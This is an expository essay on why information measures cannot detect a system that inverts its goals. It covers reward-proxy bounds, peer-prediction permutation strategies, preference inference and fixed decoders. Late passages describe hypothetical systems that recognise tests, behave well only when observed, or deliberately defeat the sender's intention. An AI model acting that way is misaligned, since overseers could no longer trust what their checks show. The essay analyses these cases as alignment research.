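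A low estimate of mutual information doesn't prove that a system is failing if the estimate is a lower bound, because the true value may still be high. Fränken and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues, for example, work with lower bounds. Proving failure would require an upper bound below the minimum needed for success.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues prove a similar bound for the reward function that a designer gives to a very capable agent. The designer's true reward function, r*, assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy, r̂. It then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on the information about r* that the proxy must carry for the average true reward to reach a safety threshold, V†.

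The threshold lies between two values. The contemporary value is the best that an agent can do if its policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward, r*. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function unrelated to r*. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern of pixels, which would probably be catastrophic. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

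The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem is then

I(r*;r̂) ≥ (1/a) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where d is the same function as in the courier's bound. Besides V̄ ≥ 0 and a proxy that reflects the environment only through r*, the theorem assumes that:

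- the agent's average true reward is at least V†;
- the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable;
- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

d(0.5‖0.01) = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

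and dividing by one millionth gives about 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a simple case. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. For a 50 percent chance of a safe outcome, the proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first in about half of all groups. Raising the success rate from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group, by the same reasoning as for the courier, so a million groups take at least 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan that lists another safe outcome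 for every case in which the earlier ones prove impossible.

Any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy must have at least as many bits as the mutual information. If the designer communicates by answering yes-or-no questions chosen without knowledge of r*, each answer carries at most 1 bit, so the designer must answer at least 2.3 million questions.

The inputs determine whether such a number is prohibitive. 2.3 million bits is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. If the attainability were one in a trillion, the minimum would be about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound includes only the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, and if one in a hundred outcomes is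 safe, fewer than 7 bits are enough. Identifying one would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extremely rare and no general rule described them.

The third assumption excludes such rules. If rewards are independent, an agent that learns one power cut is bad learns nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes belong to known groups that each have a single reward. The minimum then depends on the attainability of the best group instead of the best outcome. If the agent could reach some group half the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to 4.7 bits.

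They doubt that generalisation would help so much. They describe an extreme case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the group is no more attainable than a single outcome and the minimum stays as high as before. The outcomes people group as similar often aren't like this, since an agent that can't keep the lights on in one way can usually do so in another. The theorem is therefore better evidence that safe proxies need a minimum amount of information than of how large that minimum is for a real system.

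The second assumption is also questionable, because people's wishes often adapt to what they think is possible.

The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because even the negated reward, −r*, which would be disastrous to optimize, meets it. A proxy can also contain the true reward in a form that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the first digits of the proxy rank them in an arbitrary order without ties, and the later digits record the true reward. The proxy then carries full information about r*, but the agent acts only on the arbitrary ranking.

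A proxy with too few bits does rule out safety under these assumptions, but only for an agent that optimises without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that stays close to P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It chooses the probabilities P of its policies to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence between P and P₀

This resembles the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used at OpenAI, and λ measures how hard the agent optimises. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information achieves more than the contemporary value at some λ, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be. The result shows that a few bits can be useful to a restrained agent even when they are worthless to an unrestrained one, but it doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right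 λ.

The sign of the proxy matters even when optimisation is weak. When λ is small, the change in true reward is approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward across the policies in P₀. This covariance is positive if the two rewards tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the policies differ in true reward, the covariance is positive for a proxy equal to r* and has the same size but is negative for −r*. Even slight optimisation therefore raises true reward with r* and lowers it with −r*, although both proxies carry the same number of bits.

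## Why the sign must come from outside the data

People need something other than mutual information to tell whether a system pursues the true reward function or its negative. More data of the same kind does not help. Ten thousand deliveries show more accurately than ten how often each address and destination occur together, but a flawless courier and one with a misprinted map produce the same table of probabilities, apart from the column headings.

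The observer of the courier can check deliveries by comparing the letter on each parcel with the letter on the door, but only because the observer already knows that matching letters stand for the same house. If the addresses were numbers and the houses had only colours, the observer might see that parcels for number 3 always go to the green house and still not know whether anyone had received the right parcel. The observer would need an anchor, which is information from outside the joint statistics of goals and outcomes about which outcome serves which goal.

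Researchers in two fields have faced the question of whether a cleverer method could work without an anchor. Some design payments for reports that nobody can check, and others infer what people want by observing what they do.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Suppose a website pays Alice and Bob to rate restaurants as good or bad. It can't check the ratings because they are matters of opinion. If it paid a fixed sum per rating, the two could write "good" every time without visiting anywhere. If it paid them for agreeing, they could still write "good" every time, and a reviewer with an unusual opinion would have a reason to hide it. Researchers in peer prediction look for payments that avoid both problems by comparing people's reports with each other.

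Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose to pay each person the mutual information between their report and that of a randomly chosen peer. Bob's report takes the place of the goal and Alice's that of the outcome. Alice forms an impression of each restaurant and follows some rule, which may involve chance, for turning the impression into a report. Her report can depend on Bob's only through her impression, so the data processing inequality applies:

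I(Alice's report; Bob's report) ≤ I(Alice's impression; Bob's report)

The right-hand side is what she earns by reporting honestly, so she can't earn more with any other rule, whatever Bob does. Because mutual information is symmetric, her dishonesty can't raise Bob's pay either.

For example, suppose both reviewers like 70 percent of the restaurants and both dislike 10 percent. Only Alice likes another 10 percent, and only Bob likes the last 10 percent.

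| What the reviewers do | Pay in bits per restaurant |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.087 |
| Alice tosses a coin whenever she dislikes a restaurant | 0.037 |
| Both always write "good" | 0 |
| Alice alone swaps "good" and "bad" | 0.087 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 0.087 |

The coin destroys some of the information in Alice's impressions, but swapping "good" and "bad" only relabels them, so it destroys none. Kong and Schoenebeck call such a swap a permutation strategy and use the same example. They prove that, under certain conditions, honest reporting earns strictly more than any strategy that is not a permutation.

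### Why no other payment breaks the tie

The tie extends beyond mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a payment scheme designed without knowledge of the prior, which here is the table of how often each combination of impressions occurs, cannot always pay honest reviewers more than swapping ones. With two ratings, the proof needs only two towns. Northtown has the frequencies of the example above. In Southtown, good and bad are switched, so both reviewers dislike the same 70 percent of the restaurants and like the same 10 percent. Now suppose that some scheme pays honest reviewers more than swapping ones in both towns.

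1. Reviewers in Northtown who swap hand in the same mixture of reports as honest reviewers in Southtown, so they earn the same on average. Honest reviewers in Northtown must therefore earn more than honest reviewers in Southtown.
2. Reviewers in Southtown who swap hand in the same mixture of reports as honest reviewers in Northtown. Honest reviewers in Southtown must therefore earn more than honest reviewers in Northtown.

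These conclusions contradict each other, so no such scheme exists. With more than two ratings, a chain of towns leads back to the first town and to the same contradiction.

The proof holds for any formula and any number of restaurants. It also covers schemes in which reviewers give more than a rating. In the Bayesian truth serum, for example, reviewers predict how others will answer, but those who swap their ratings can swap their predictions too.

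A website operator who knows the prior can sometimes tell swapped reports from honest ones. An operator who knows that reviewers like most restaurants will notice when only 20 percent of the ratings are "good". But if reviewers like exactly half of all restaurants and disagree equally often in both directions, swapped reports have the same frequencies as honest ones. Even an operator with complete knowledge of the prior would then have to know something about a particular restaurant to detect the swap.

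### Scores that need only a few questions

Mutual information also has a practical problem. The website has only a limited number of ratings, not the probabilities themselves, and no formula applied to a fixed number of ratings gives the right mutual information on average. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies all scores that are zero for independent reports and never rise when someone garbles a report. It shows that, when only two reports are possible, every such score stays the same if one person swaps them.

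If garbling the reports can never raise a score, as with mutual information, then swapping them leaves the score unchanged. Swapping can't raise the score, and it can't lower it either, because swapping back would then raise it. This holds for any number of possible reports.

One such score uses the determinant of the table of reports:

D = [p(good,good) p(bad,bad) − p(good,bad) p(bad,good)]²

For the two honest reviewers, the squared determinant is (0.7 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1)² = 0.06² = 0.0036. If Alice alone swaps, the determinant becomes −0.06, but its square is still 0.0036. Four restaurants are enough for an estimate of the square that is right on average. The website divides them into two groups, makes a table of counts for each, and multiplies the two tables' determinants, with a suitable scaling. Alice's swap reverses the sign of both determinants, so their product stays the same.

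Aznag and colleagues prove that with three questions or fewer, the only score that qualifies is always zero. With two possible reports and four or five questions, the only nonzero scores that qualify are the squared determinant and its rescaled versions, and with six or more questions there are others. More data therefore gives the website more scores to choose from, but they all have the same tie.

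The expression in brackets has a sign, which squaring removes. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) also removes it, by defining the measure as the determinant's absolute value. A signed version would give people a reason to lie. If Bob had swapped his ratings, an honest Alice would get −0.06, and she could raise this to +0.06 by swapping hers. Kong also describes a wider family of measures, which score each table by the volume of all the tables that garbling could turn it into. Garbling can turn honest reports into swapped ones and back, so both get the same score.

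### Payments that take the peer's honesty for granted

Some payments have a sign, but only relative to the peer's reports. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) describes two hospitals that sell their opinions on whether medical images show benign or malignant growths. One possible payment is how often the hospitals' labels agree on the same image, minus how often one hospital's label for an image agrees with the other's label for a different image.

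With the frequencies from the restaurants, two honest sellers would get 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12 each. If one swapped its labels, both would get −0.12, but if both swapped, they would get 0.12 again. Kong and colleagues assume that the hospitals do not know each other's identity at first, so they can't arrange a joint swap, and a hospital that swaps risks being the only one.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) analyses several ways of scoring reports, assuming that Bob is honest. One is the peer truth serum, which awards 1/R(x) points when Alice and Bob both report x, where R(x) is the publicly known frequency of x. It favours honesty if Alice's impressions predict Bob's in the right direction, which for two ratings means that they are positively correlated. In the restaurant example, a match on "good" earns 1/0.8 = 1.25 points and a match on "bad" earns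 1/0.2 = 5.

| What the reviewers do | Average points per restaurant |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 1.375 |
| Alice alone swaps | 0.625 |
| Both swap | 3.625 |

If Bob is honest, Alice does best by being honest too. But if the website keeps using the old frequencies, two reviewers who both swap earn more than twice as much as an honest pair. So knowing the prior protects the website only if it uses the prior to check the direction of the reports.

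The same problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design a payment for people who each say which of two items they prefer. The payment relies on preferences tending to be consistent: someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, will usually prefer a to c. If everyone reports the opposite of their preference, the reports are just as consistent, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking. Chen, Feng and Yu accept that honesty pays no more than this reversal, and cite Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that no payment can do better without additional knowledge of the prior. A model trained on the reversed comparisons would learn to favour the answers that people like least.

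Kong and Schoenebeck do not regard the tie as a serious weakness. They point out that permutation strategies seem unnatural and risky and take as much effort as telling the truth. This is convincing for human reviewers, who have used the word "good" all their lives and would need to agree on a new meaning, but much less so for a system that training has shaped only to raise the score. Such a system has no prior habit of using the labels correctly unless something other than the score has given it one.

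### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, designers try to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of writing one by hand. They usually assume that the person chooses the best action, perhaps with random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a task will take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing in advance how rational the person is.

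They use the following definitions:

- A reward function, R, gives every action in every state of the world a value between −1 and 1.
- A policy, π, specifies which action the person takes in each state.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.
- A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if p(R) = π.

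Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never come up. No further observation could teach the observer anything, so any remaining uncertainty can't be due to a lack of data.

For any planner p, they define the negated planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as if it were its negative: −p(R) = p(−R). Now give this planner the negated reward function:

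−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A goal paired with a planner that always picks the best action for it produces the same behaviour in every state as the opposite goal paired with a planner that always picks the worst. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains. This person may want to stay dry and plan well, or may want to get wet and plan so badly that they always choose the action that best keeps the rain off.

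Behaviour alone does not rule out any other goal either, because some planner produces π whatever the reward function. An observer trying to serve the person's goals therefore risks doing great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and co-workers showing that, for any policy the observer chooses, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

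### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation barely separates (p, R) from (−p, −R), even though a person who wants to get wet and plans perfectly backwards seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Anyone who has a program for one pair can obtain the other by adding two minus signs, so the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most a small constant.

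A program's length depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make the correct pair extremely short. But designing such a language requires knowing the correct pair, so the information that fixes the sign would still come from outside the data. In an ordinary language, reversing a sign takes very little code.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour may even be ones that nobody would accept. A planner that ignores its reward function, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is among the simplest pairs compatible with any policy. So is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than these, because it must record details such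 as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate or for wine. This argument is qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture, but the result about the sign does not depend on it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. The paper connects this to David Hume's argument that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" without a further premise.

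The assumption that settles the sign can be very weak. In a common model of imperfect choice, the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is its total reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Reversing the signs of both β and V leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers who use the model take β to be positive, so they assume that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. This assumption is plausible for most people in most situations, but it does not come from the data.

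### People read one another's wishes all the time

People regularly work out what others want, and different observers often agree. If someone runs after a departing bus, nobody concludes that the runner wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this as an objection to their own argument. They answer that the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These include ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

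The logic of the answer is sound. A person watching the runner draws on a lifetime of wanting things and knowing how it feels to miss a bus. The objection shows that the necessary assumptions exist and that people can apply them without effort, but not that a machine could recover them from a record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of rationality differ between cultures and change with the order of the questions.

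Looking inside the decision-maker may help, but it also requires an anchor. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and must decide whether to call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Two goals that are exact opposites in this situation could each explain her choice. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he will.

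If she were a computer program, her code might show whether she was trying to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But an observer can tell the versions apart only by knowing that a variable named something like "probability of winning" stands for that probability, and nothing in a human brain carries such a label. Watching her on other evenings, when she knew her opponent's cards, would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing a conclusion from this already relies on normative assumptions.

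### How small the anchor can be

The anchor has to come from outside the data, but it doesn't have to be large. Suppose an observer can see which outcome a system produces for each goal, and knows that each outcome serves exactly one goal, but doesn't know which goal. If N ways to match outcomes to goals remain possible and all are equally likely, the anchor must contain log₂ N bits.

| What the observer has to identify | Possibilities | Size of the anchor |
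|---|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes serves which of two goals | 2 | 1 bit |
| The same for four unrelated goals | 4! = 24 | 4.6 bits |
| The same for eight unrelated goals | 8! = 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| The direction of eight stations on a line, if their order is known | 2 | 1 bit |
| The starting point of eight stations on a circle, if order and direction are known | 8 | 3 bits |

For four unrelated goals, telling the observer which of the four outcomes serves goal A takes 2 bits. Goal B then has three possible outcomes (1.6 bits), goal C has two (1 bit), and goal D has only one left. For n unrelated goals, the observer needs at most log₂(n!) bits, and any hint that makes some assignments more likely than others reduces that number. For a hundred unrelated goals, the maximum is 525 bits, or about 66 bytes. Structure reduces the number much more, because once the observer knows the order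 of the stations on a line, the anchor takes 1 bit however many stations there are.

Detecting a fault takes less information than repairing it. If all 24 maps for four houses are equally likely, learning whether every parcel arrives at the right house provides 0.25 bits on average. If some parcels go to the wrong house, 23 maps remain possible, and the sender still doesn't know how to get a parcel to house A.

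Some bits of the anchor also matter more than others. If the pharmacy robot could have reversed any of its eight choices, the full anchor is 8 bits, one for each choice. A pharmacist with time to check only one choice should check the medicine.

### How many outcomes to check

A system that makes mistakes may do the wrong thing once by accident, so a single check may not be enough. Suppose a courier serves two houses and has a score of 0.531 bits. If he is equally reliable for both, the U-shaped curve leaves only two possible success rates, 90 percent and 10 percent. Someone then checks whether a parcel reached the right house. A correct delivery is nine times as likely at 90 percent as at 10 percent, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of 90 percent by nine, and each wrong delivery divides them by nine.

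If the odds start even, they become 9^k to 1 after k more successes than failures. Three successes in a row, or four successes and one failure, give odds of 9³ = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9 percent. An observer who continues until the difference reaches three in either direction needs 3.7 checks on average.

| Possible success rates | Change in the odds per check | Net successes for at least 729 to 1 | Average number of checks |
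|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 9 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 75% or 25% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 60% or 40% | 1.5 | 17 | 85 |
| 51% or 49% | 1.04 | 165 | about 8,200 |

The sign is therefore harder to find when the mutual information is low, but getting it wrong also does less harm, because a courier who is right 49 percent of the time is hardly worse than one who is right 51 percent.

These figures assume that the checks are independent, that the checked cases are typical, and that the checker can recognise the right outcome. If the checker misjudges one delivery in ten, an apparent success multiplies the odds by only 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, and three net successes give 95 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. A checker who always confuses right and wrong would become just as confident of the wrong answer. A second checker who supervises the first does not help if both share the confusion. At some point, someone must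 know which outcomes count as success without relying on the same data.

In the 2019 accident at OpenAI, the raters supplied the correct sign, but a bug then reversed it. Anyone who read a few of the model's new continuations would have noticed.

### Asking for the opposite

If a few checks show that a system does the reverse of what people ask, they can correct for this by asking for the reverse, when the system applies a fixed one-to-one map to the request. For example, if a courier who serves two houses delivers to the right one 10 percent of the time, the sender can swap the addresses and get a success rate of 90 percent. The same remedy works for a planner that works backwards. Because −p(−R) = p(R), a designer who gives it the negative of the intended reward function gets the behaviour that the original planner would have produced from the intended one.

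The correction is only partial if the system has discarded information. On the straight track with eight stations, the minimiser always stops at one of the two ends. Someone who wants it to go to station 2 can ask for station 6, which sends it to station 0. The best choice of requests reduces the mean distance between the intended station and the actual stop from 5.5 stations to 1.5. If a saboteur picks at random among the three houses not named on the parcel, the parcel has at most a one-in-three chance of reaching the intended house, whatever the sender writes on it.

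A more serious failure occurs when the system responds to the sender's real intention rather than the words. Suppose the sender wants a parcel to go east.

| Courier | The sender writes "east" | The sender writes "west" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the address | East | West |
| Reverses the address | West | East |
| Works out the sender's real wish and defeats it | West | West |

As long as the sender always writes the true destination, the last two couriers behave identically, so checking ordinary parcels cannot distinguish them. The sender can tell them apart by sometimes writing an address other than the true destination. This may fail with a system that uses other clues, such as past orders or private messages, because it might recognise the request as a test.

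The remedy can also fail if the map changes between checking and use. The odds of 729 to 1 apply to the system at the time of the checks. If there is a 5 percent chance that it will behave the opposite way afterwards, the observer can't be more than 95 percent sure of its direction in use, even after a thousand perfect checks. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a company's delivery robot reverses every address, and the company fixes the fault overnight. A customer who has learned to write the opposite address, and doesn't hear about the repair, will then have every parcel delivered to the wrong house.

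Checking a few random cases during use guards against such changes, provided the system can't tell the checked cases from the others. The gardener that plants what the owner wants only when it perceives an observer would pass every inspection it noticed. An owner who first saw its unobserved work might start asking for the opposite of what they want. If the gardener took that request at face value and knew the owner was watching, it would plant the wrong garden.

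## Measures that restore the sign, and what each must be told

An observer who knows which outcome serves which goal can check a few deliveries by hand. Designers can also build that knowledge into the score, so that a system that does the opposite of what people ask scores lower than one that ignores them. Such measures differ mainly in what the designer must supply, from a simple rule for reading outcomes to a complete utility function.

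### A decoder chosen in advance

One way of writing mutual information shows where the sign disappears:

I(G;S) = H(G) + Σ p(g,s) log₂ p(g|s)

Here p(g|s) is the true posterior, the actual probability of goal g after the observer sees outcome s. It comes from the record of the system's behaviour. For the courier with the misprinted map, the record shows that every parcel delivered to house B was meant for A, so the formula already includes the information needed to infer the intended house from the wrong one.

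A fixed decoder, q(g|s), is a rule for reading a goal off an outcome that the designer chooses in advance and does not fit to the system's behaviour. For two equally common houses, the rule might be that a parcel was meant for the house where it ended up with probability 90 percent, and for the other house with probability 10 percent. Using q in place of the true posterior gives a new score:

J = H(G) + Σ p(g,s) log₂ q(g|s)

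Subtracting this from mutual information leaves

I(G;S) − J = Σ p(g,s) log₂ [p(g|s)/q(g|s)]

For each outcome, the sum over goals is a KL divergence. The KL divergence of p from q is Σ p(g) log₂ [p(g)/q(g)], the average number of bits that someone loses by expecting q when p is true. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over outcomes gives

J = I(G;S) − average KL divergence of the true posterior from the decoder

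The new score therefore equals mutual information if the decoder describes the system correctly, and is lower if it does not.

| Courier's success rate | I(G;S) | Average KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 2.536 | −2.005 |
| 0% | 1 | 3.322 | −2.322 |

J is a straight line when plotted against the success rate, and it touches the U-shaped curve at 90 percent. Each extra percentage point of success adds 0.032 bits to J, whatever the starting rate. Training on J would therefore lead the delivery robot that starts at 45 percent towards correct deliveries, whereas training on mutual information made it get every delivery wrong.

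A negative score does not prove that a system is inverted. The score is zero at a success rate of about 73 percent, so a courier who is right 70 percent of the time scores −0.10 bits. This threshold depends on how confident the decoder is. If its confidence is 60 percent instead of 90, the couriers who are right 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time score 0.20, −0.03 and −0.26 bits. If its confidence is 100 percent, a single wrong delivery makes the score minus infinity.

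So the designer has to supply the anchor, at most log₂(n!) bits for n unrelated goals, and a level of confidence. This amounts to choosing a utility, because J is a constant plus the goal achievement for u(g,s) = log₂ q(g|s). A decoder that is equally confident about everything treats everything as equally important, as the pharmacy robots show when the decoder expects 90 percent success on each of the eight choices:

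| Robot | Goal achievement | I(G;S) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 100 | 8 bits | 6.78 bits |
| Gets the medicine right, packs at random | 96.5 | 1 bit | −4.31 bits |
| Gets the packaging right, picks the medicine at random | 53.5 | 7 bits | 5.20 bits |
| Gets the packaging right, always picks the wrong medicine | 7 | 8 bits | 3.61 bits |

The wrong medicine now lowers the score, but only by as much as a wrong box colour. A designer could correct this by keeping 90 percent for the medicine and using 50.6 percent for each detail of the packaging. J then rises by 0.034 bits for every point a robot earns and ranks the robots in the same order as their points. But those percentages now encode the utility and no longer describe how reliable anyone expects the robot to be.

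In *The IM Algorithm*, Barber and Agakov (2003) derived J as a lower bound on mutual information and showed that raising J raises a lower bound on how often the decoder recovers the original message. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the system to raise J while the decoder stays fixed and adjusting the decoder while the system stays fixed.

The second step removes the sign. Refitting the decoder to the courier who is right 10 percent of the time makes it decode "east" as "west", which raises his score from −2.005 to +0.531 bits. In skill discovery, training refits the discriminator in the same way.

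In a test on decoding mobile-phone signals, Barber and Agakov left a few poor results out of a plot because the bound on mutual information was negative. That makes sense when estimating mutual information, which is never negative, but someone looking for inverted systems would want to examine those results.

### A bettor who takes tips at face value

The score J also has a financial meaning. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives results over a private wire before they become common knowledge and can still bet at the original odds. Suppose the wire carries tips on races between two equally good horses, and a winning bet returns twice the stake. After each tip, the gambler bets 90 percent of their money on the named horse and 10 percent on the other.

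The money is multiplied by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 if the tip is right and by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 if it is wrong. Averaging the base-2 logarithms of these factors gives J. More generally, if a bet on g pays 1/p(g) times the stake and the gambler stakes the share q(g|s) of the money on g after tip s, the money is multiplied by q(g|s)/p(g) when the outcome is g. The average logarithm is again H(G) + Σ p(g,s) log₂ q(g|s).

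| How often the tips are right | Average growth per race | What €1,000 typically becomes after ten races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 bits | about €39,700 |
| 50% | −0.737 bits | about €6 |
| 10%, taken at face value | −2.005 bits | less than a tenth of a cent |
| 10%, with the stakes swapped | 0.531 bits | about €39,700 |

The reversed tips are as valuable as the good ones to a gambler who knows they are reversed, but they ruin a gambler who doesn't. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) summarises Kelly's result that, when an informant may be wrong, mutual information is the increase in the maximum growth rate. Only a gambler who reads the tips correctly gets that maximum. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) states the general principle that the gain depends on how closely the bets track the outcomes.

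The example also explains why an indifferent system scores below zero. A score of zero corresponds to a gambler who ignores the tips and splits the money evenly, which leaves it unchanged. A gambler who trusts worthless tips is overconfident and loses money. Verkes, in a student report on Kelly's work, discusses the extreme case of betting everything on each tip. This gives the highest expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing it will eventually lose everything. The decoder with 100 percent confidence corresponds to this gambler.

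Kelly wanted to give information a value without an arbitrary cost function. He used a gambler's winnings, which works only because the gambler already knows which horse each symbol on the wire stands for.

### Robots that have to reach a given position

Many robots already train with a fixed decoder, although their designers rarely describe it that way. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a robot receives a goal, such as a position, and earns more reward the closer it gets. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is information maximisation with a decoder that nobody adjusts. The decoder is a normal distribution centred on the robot's actual position s, with a fixed variance σ². In natural units,

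log q(g|s) = constant − ‖g − s‖²/(2σ²)

Raising J therefore means reducing the mean squared distance between the goal and the position. For the robots on the straight track with eight stations, this distance separates systems that mutual information treats as equal:

| Robot on the straight track | I(G;S) | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the right station | 3 bits | 0 |
| Stops at station 1 or 6 | 1 bit | 1.5 |
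| Stops at a random station | 0 bits | 10.5 |
| Mirror image | 3 bits | 21 |
| Minimiser | 1 bit | 31.5 |

Choi and colleagues note that the fixed decoder generally gives a very loose bound on mutual information, but that earlier researchers had found it to teach useful skills reliably, because the reward does not change during training. The looseness helps a designer who cares about the sign, because the gap between the bound J and I(G;S) is the KL divergence that penalizes the mirror-image robot.

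Part of a decoder can be set in advance and the rest learned. In one variant, Choi and colleagues kept the decoder centred on the robot's position but let training adjust the variance along each dimension. They tested it on a simulated point that moved in two dimensions, with random gusts disturbing one of them. The learned spread was 0.368 in the calm dimension and 1.648 in the windy one, so errors in the calm dimension counted for more. In a version with ten dimensions, the point reached its goals in the calm dimension faster than it did when all dimensions were weighted equally.

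This variant keeps the sign, because the decoder still assigns higher probability to goals near the robot. But it gives most weight to what is easy to control, which may not be what matters. If the medicine's name were the hardest choice for the pharmacy robot to read, this approach would give less weight to a wrong medicine.

A second variant centres the decoder on As, where A is a trainable matrix, and this can lose the sign. If positions are measured from the middle of the track and A becomes −1, the decoder predicts every goal at the mirror image of the robot's position, and the mirror-image robot gets a perfect score. Whether a partly trained decoder protects against inversion therefore depends on which part the designer fixes.

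*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) uses the same fixed decoder in a system that also learns which goals to set. The objective for the part that pursues the goals reduces to ordinary goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, because H(G) does not depend on how well the robot performs. The decoder guarantees that the robot moves towards the goals it receives, whether or not anyone wanted them.

### Orderings and preferences

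If goals and outcomes both run from low to high, a rank correlation needs no decoder. Spearman's rho, one of the measures that satisfy Scarsini's axioms, compares an item's rank among the goals with its rank among the outcomes. If n goals are equally common and each leads to a different outcome,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between the two ranks. On the straight track, the robot that stops at the right station gets +1, a robot that stops at random averages 0 and the mirror image gets −1. The minimiser gets only −0.87, although it does more harm than the mirror image, because it uses just two stops and so follows the order less closely.

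To use a rank correlation, the designer must supply both orderings and the direction in which they should agree. The direction is easy to overlook. In the leaking-battery task, the obedient robot takes the battery to the far end of the track and scores −0.87, while the robot that leaves it at the worker's feet scores +1. Rank correlation also ignores how far the robot moves. A robot that stays near the middle and moves one millimetre for each station requested scores +1, although on average it stops almost two stations from the correct one.

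Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure in 2008 that requires an ordering of outcomes only. A system's optimisation power is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

For a courier with four houses, a correct delivery scores log₂ (4/1) = 2 bits. A wrong one scores log₂ (4/4) = 0 bits, because all four houses are at least as good as a wrong one. A courier who ignores the address averages 0.5 bits. This correctly ranks that courier between one who always delivers to the right house and one who always delivers to a wrong one, although chance performance scores above zero.

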